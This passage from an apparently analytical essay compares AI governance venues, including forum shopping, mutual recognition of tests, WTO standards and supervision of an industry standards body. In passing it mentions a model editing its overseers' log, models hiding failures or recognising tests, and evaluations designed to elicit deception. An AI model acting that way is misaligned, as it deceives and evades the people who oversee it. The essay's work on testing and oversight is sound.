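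Legislators will need to revise these definitions as testing improves, but California has only partly provided for this. The Department of Technology's yearly review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident or that definition's exclusion for tests designed to elicit deception.

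## What the cases share and how inconsistency could be reduced

Nothing on record suggests that Europe's experts and California's legislators defined a reportable incident differently on purpose. Other conflicts began with a deliberate choice of venue. The table applies the four-part test to the main cases.

| Case | Alternatives open | Expected gain | Documented intent | Pressure on another venue | Classification |
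|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2025 mandate | Institute network, ISO | Lighter foreign rules, American-led standards | Yes | Unproven | Attempted regime shifting |
| Moving the US cyber benchmark to the NSA | Commerce Department | Secrecy, hacking expertise | Domestic reasons only | None known | Reorganisation with accidental effects abroad |
| Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws | Congress, courts, agencies | One federal rule in place of many | Yes | Unproven | Closest to strategic inconsistency |
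| American votes against the UN panel | Domestic testing | Less international oversight | Yes | None; the panel went ahead | Refusal to take part |
| WAICO | UN, ISO, ITU | A founder's influence over rules | Yes | None known | Early regime shifting |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Federal body, Frontier Model Forum | Predictable rules that the founders help to write | Yes for founding it, not for weakening rules | None known | Early regime shifting |
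| OpenAI's letter to California | EU code, federal testing agreement | Fewer state duties | Yes | Unproven | Forum shopping |
| Meta's refusal to sign the EU code | Other proof of compliance | More freedom in how it complies | Yes | None known | Forum shopping |
| Anthropic's release of Mythos 5.1 without British tests | American testers | Possibly goodwill in Washington | No | None so far | Possible forum shopping |
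| ISO certificates and OECD reports | Government testing | Customers' trust at modest cost | Companies gave other reasons | None known | Unproven forum shopping |
| Late European standards | Nobody chose a venue | More time for providers | No | Yes; lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules | Accidental |
| European and Californian definitions of an incident | Nobody chose a venue | None apparent | No | None known | Accidental |

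None of these is strategic inconsistency in the strict sense, which requires someone to write a conflicting rule in order to change another. Trump's order comes closest, because it told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. But the order did not create that standard, and the conflicting rules would not have equal authority, because a valid federal rule outranks a state one. Most of the other texts are compatible, so a developer can obey California, sign the European code and hold an ISO certificate at the same time. The clearest pressure in the table came from a delay that nobody is known to have planned.

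Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, interpreted WAICO similarly a month before its founders signed the agreement. They compared 15 AI governance bodies and texts, and found that no established multilateral body combined an agenda centred on development with membership open to every state without a test of shared values. That gap gives many countries a reason to join WAICO even if they have no objection to existing test methods, so its membership figures are weak evidence of support for Chinese standards.

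Developers mostly choose among existing venues or ask one venue to defer to another. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) noticed this early on, when leading companies joined the OECD's expert group on AI but did not seem to give UN meetings the same priority. The Standards Authority is the main exception, but its founders can't make anyone join. States can found an organisation by treaty, vote against one or withdraw from it, and classify the evidence others would need.

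Chesterman (2026) argues in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that governments and companies hold different kinds of power. Governments control markets and the supply of advanced chips, while companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. A remedy may therefore lack access to models if only governments accept it, and will lack penalties if only companies do.

### The argument for many venues

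Some experts think the overlap doesn't need to be fixed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* treats incompatible national rules as the new reality rather than a failure. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a distributed system suits AI better than a central one. Models change quickly and surprise even their developers, so no single body is likely to know enough or move fast enough to govern them. If several bodies work on the same problem, one can fail without stopping the rest, and governments can see which approach works.

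Small groups can also start work before everyone agrees. The G7 began discussing AI in 2016, the OECD turned that work into principles by 2019, and the G20 drew on them. Kerry and colleagues' main precedent is the internet, whose protocols come from loosely connected organisations with no central authority. They admit that it is also a warning, because engineers had to add security and privacy later. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) also draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on water and fisheries, in which public and private bodies managed a shared resource together with none of them in charge.

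Different rules may also achieve the same purpose. *Global majority is building international AI governance through cooperation, not competition* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2025) reports that researchers at Cambridge call this functional equivalence. They studied 327 policy documents and press releases from four forums, including the African Union and the G20, and concluded that countries can reach similar accountability by different means. Forcing countries to adopt one text could produce weaker rules. Participants at a meeting summarised in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) warned that harmonisation can sink to the lowest common denominator.

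The AI cases support part of this. When the White House stopped its testing centre from publishing evaluations, the British institute kept publishing. The European code and California's law also cover different failures of control, some of which a single definition might miss.

Overlapping bodies provide redundancy only if the second can do its job without permission from the first or from the developer. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute, which had no power to object. Experiments with different rules also teach little when nobody can compare the results. American cyber scores are secret, California keeps individual incident reports confidential, and some companies that filed reports with the OECD resisted a ranking. Functional equivalence is hard to establish from policy documents, which show what governments meant to do but not whether their rules made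 models safer. If a model edits its overseers' log without hurting anyone, that may be a reportable incident in California but is not one in Europe, so the two regimes are not equivalent for that event.

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, Floridi makes the more fundamental objection that powerful actors benefit from fragmentation and can keep it going indefinitely, so those best placed to end it have the least reason to do so. Each declaration without enforcement also makes the next one less credible. The objection fits the American votes against the UN panel better than it fits Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which asked for federal oversight before they planned a private body.

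Floridi distinguishes soft law that leads to binding rules from soft law that replaces them. The signs of the first kind are a review date, a timetable for legislation, duties for named actors and some form of monitoring. The Joint Commitment has duties for named actors and some form of monitoring but no timetable for legislation, although its signatories said that a law might make sense over time.

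The cases therefore justify having several rule-makers, but not keeping the evidence in separate places. Kerry and colleagues themselves accept that diverging rules can lead to a race to the bottom or let companies exploit the differences.

### A single central body

A central organisation would write the tests, settle conflicts between rules and perhaps inspect developers. Cihon and colleagues use the WTO as an example of how strong such a body can become. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental law has no equivalent authority, and the Montreal Protocol shows the problems this can cause. The protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Taking part in one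 body would also be cheaper for poor countries and campaign groups, which can't send experts to every meeting.

One argument against a central body is that it can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to bring 125 parties to a 38 per cent cut. A central body can also be hard to reform, and it gives lobbyists a single target. It must also balance strict rules against wide membership. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They recommend watching whether the existing bodies conflict, coordinate and fill gaps before deciding whether to centralise.

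Altman and others prefer nuclear power as the precedent. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957 and agreed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first bombs. The agency's inspectors verify declared nuclear material in most of the world, but they failed to find Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agency would find hidden activity harder to detect, because a model's weights are a file that someone can copy in hours, while uranium is a material that inspectors can weigh.

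The United States and China would both have to agree, because most frontier developers are in one or the other. The United States would lose control of its secret benchmark, China would have to let outsiders examine Chinese models, and developers could no longer choose their tester. Chesterman argues that changes of this size usually follow a crisis, and notes that governments discussing AI at the UN in 2024 had little interest in an ambitious institution and even less money for one. The American vote against a scientific panel that can't prescribe anything suggests that interest has not grown.

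Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) consider it more realistic to strengthen existing institutions and the coordination between them. Four other remedies are meant to do this in different ways.

### Deference between institutions

*Connecting regimes* (Elsig, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that international organisations regularly defer to one another's authority, so unranked bodies need not stay disorderly. Intellectual property again provides the precedent. The negotiators of TRIPS required WTO members to comply with most of the Berne Convention, which the UN's patent and copyright agency, WIPO, administers, so they did not need to write a complete copyright code. The WTO could then enforce the text of WIPO's treaty, and standards that countries had regarded as optional became almost mandatory.

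This made the rules more coherent but not neutral. Elsig and colleagues examined more than 500 trade agreements signed between 1992 and 2018 and found that, on intellectual property, the agreements cited TRIPS more often than any other treaty. Rich countries used such references to reinforce the rules they liked, while influential developing countries contested those rules by securing references to rival texts, such as the biodiversity convention.

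The lesson for AI is that states should adopt rules written elsewhere but keep the power to enforce them. Under California's clause on incident reports, a developer can choose to follow a federal rule, and the state can sue if the developer breaks it. OpenAI's proposal would have had the state give up both writing the rules and enforcing them.

Deference requires the fewest parties to agree of any remedy, since one legislature can adopt it alone, although the EU would have to amend the AI Act before compliance with an American rule could replace a European duty. The deferring state loses control over definitions, and its residents lose protection if the other body relaxes its rules unnoticed. Developers would write fewer reports but could exploit fewer differences between rules. No federal agency has yet written an incident-reporting rule that would qualify under the American states' deference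 clauses.

### Mutual recognition of test results

Under mutual recognition, a regulator in one country accepts a test done in another. The chemical industry has the most encouraging precedent. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept each other's safety data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed test guidelines and good laboratory practice. Each government inspects the laboratories in its own territory. Countries still make their own decisions, so one can ban a substance that another allows on the same evidence. The OECD estimates that the system saves governments and companies more than €300 million a year, and several non-members have joined.

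A broader agreement between the EU and the United States, which took effect in 1998 and covered six sectors, did less well. Recognition worked for telecommunications equipment, but the parts on medical devices and electrical safety never operated as planned. Recognition of drug factory inspections took about two decades, until 2019, and came after each side had built trust in the other's inspectors by examining them.

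For AI, an institute in Tokyo might accept the results and logs of a British test of whether a model hides its failures, then apply its own limit. Developers would probably welcome this, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that they won't want to arrange access in many different ways or repeat evaluations that yield the same evidence. The United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* goes further, proposing that countries recognise safety certificates and that developers carry auditable "governance passports" for their models. Accepting a certificate is riskier than accepting data, because it also means accepting somebody else's judgement of the evidence.

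The obvious objection is that fewer tests will find fewer problems. Suppose a test detects a hidden failure 60 per cent of the time. Two institutes whose tests err independently would together detect

1 − 0.4² = 0.84, or 84 per cent.

If the second institute accepts the first one's result instead, detection stays at 60 per cent. It would also stay there if both ran the same test and the model recognised the test both times. Accepting the first result therefore reduces safety only when the second test would have differed from the first. Institutes could accept each other's results from shared methods and use the time saved to try new methods.

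There is currently little to recognise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments name the same kinds of test but rarely state thresholds. Only two jurisdictions, India and New South Wales, had documents that included tests of whether people can stop or override a system. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership of the international accreditation arrangements as one measure of cross-border capacity. These arrangements help a company use an ISO certificate abroad, but they cover the competence of auditors and laboratories, not the validity of any test of deception.

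The national institutes and their governments would have to agree, and so would developers wherever access remains voluntary. The United States would have to share results it now keeps secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that the United States had already withdrawn from joint testing commitments, which left the network's coordination "increasingly nominal". That may be too bleak, since the members agreed on a testing guide three months later, though agreeing on a guide is not the same as sharing results. Britain could lose some of its special position if other institutes' tests counted equally. Countries without an institute would depend on other countries to decide what to test.

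### International standards under WTO rules

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade already discourages conflicting rules. It requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that follows these standards and pursues an aim such as safety is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another government can challenge that presumption.

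The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for one European species. Peru, which exports a Pacific species, challenged the rule under this duty, citing an international food standard that allowed the name with a qualifier such as the country of origin. Peru won in 2002, and the EU changed its rules the next year. A foreign developer's government could in principle use the same argument against a national AI test that did not use an ISO method.

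Governments disagree about which bodies produce international standards. In 2000 the WTO's members agreed on six principles for them, including openness, transparency and consensus, but did not list the bodies that qualify. The United States says that any organisation that follows the principles can qualify, including private American ones such as the engineers' association IEEE. The EU favours ISO, IEC and the ITU, where countries take part through national delegations.

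A 2012 ruling by the WTO's Appellate Body narrowed the choice. Mexico had relied on a dolphin-protection agreement in a dispute over American tuna labels, but the Appellate Body held that the organisation behind it was not open enough because new parties needed an invitation to join. The Standards Authority would fail that test if it admitted only developers its founders approved of. WAICO is open to any state but would still have to show recognised work on standards.

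This remedy has three weaknesses for frontier AI. First, the agreement covers goods, but developers mostly sell access to their models as an online service, and the WTO's services agreement has no equally strong duty. WTO members could extend the rule to services only by agreement, which they rarely reach. Second, the Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments, so a losing government can appeal and leave the case unresolved. Third, no international standard yet sets a test for deception.

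If an international standard existed, the countries with the most influence in its committee would gain from the rule. The EU would have the most to lose, because other governments could challenge a stricter European test. It could argue that the international standard was ineffective for its purpose, but it would have to defend that claim before a panel of trade experts.

### A public regulator over an industry body

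The last remedy would put the developers' Standards Authority under a government agency that approved its rules and could overturn its decisions. The industry would contribute expertise and money, and the agency would make sure the Authority did not simply serve its largest members.

American stockbroking shows why this is necessary and how it can work. In 1996 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to police dealers who kept the gap between buying and selling prices on Nasdaq artificially wide. The association promised to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board. The supervisor corrected the industry body, but only after two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, had spotted the pattern in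 price quotes in 1994. Outsiders have no comparable data on frontier models, so an AI supervisor would depend much more on what the industry body told it.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that outside board members can develop conflicts of interest over time, a concern people have also raised about FINRA. It compares developers that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. It proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing tools but not for the work of defining "safe" and "tested". This would be stricter than Hassabis's proposal or the private plan, and the founders would lose the influence that comes with funding the rules.

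The president could arrange some supervision by executive order, but only Congress could make membership compulsory. The companies are divided. According to 李's report for the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang stalled the draft order for a federal version. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further. Meta and Nvidia's consent is therefore politically important, even though neither helped plan the authority. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to entry and make it hard for some competitors, especially developers of open models, to take part in setting standards. The working group had not decided how to divide testing with the government's centre.

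A public supervisor could reduce conflicts inside the United States without reducing those abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to let an industry-funded American body judge international standards. They would have more reason to accept its test data if their own institutes could inspect the laboratories and repeat the tests.
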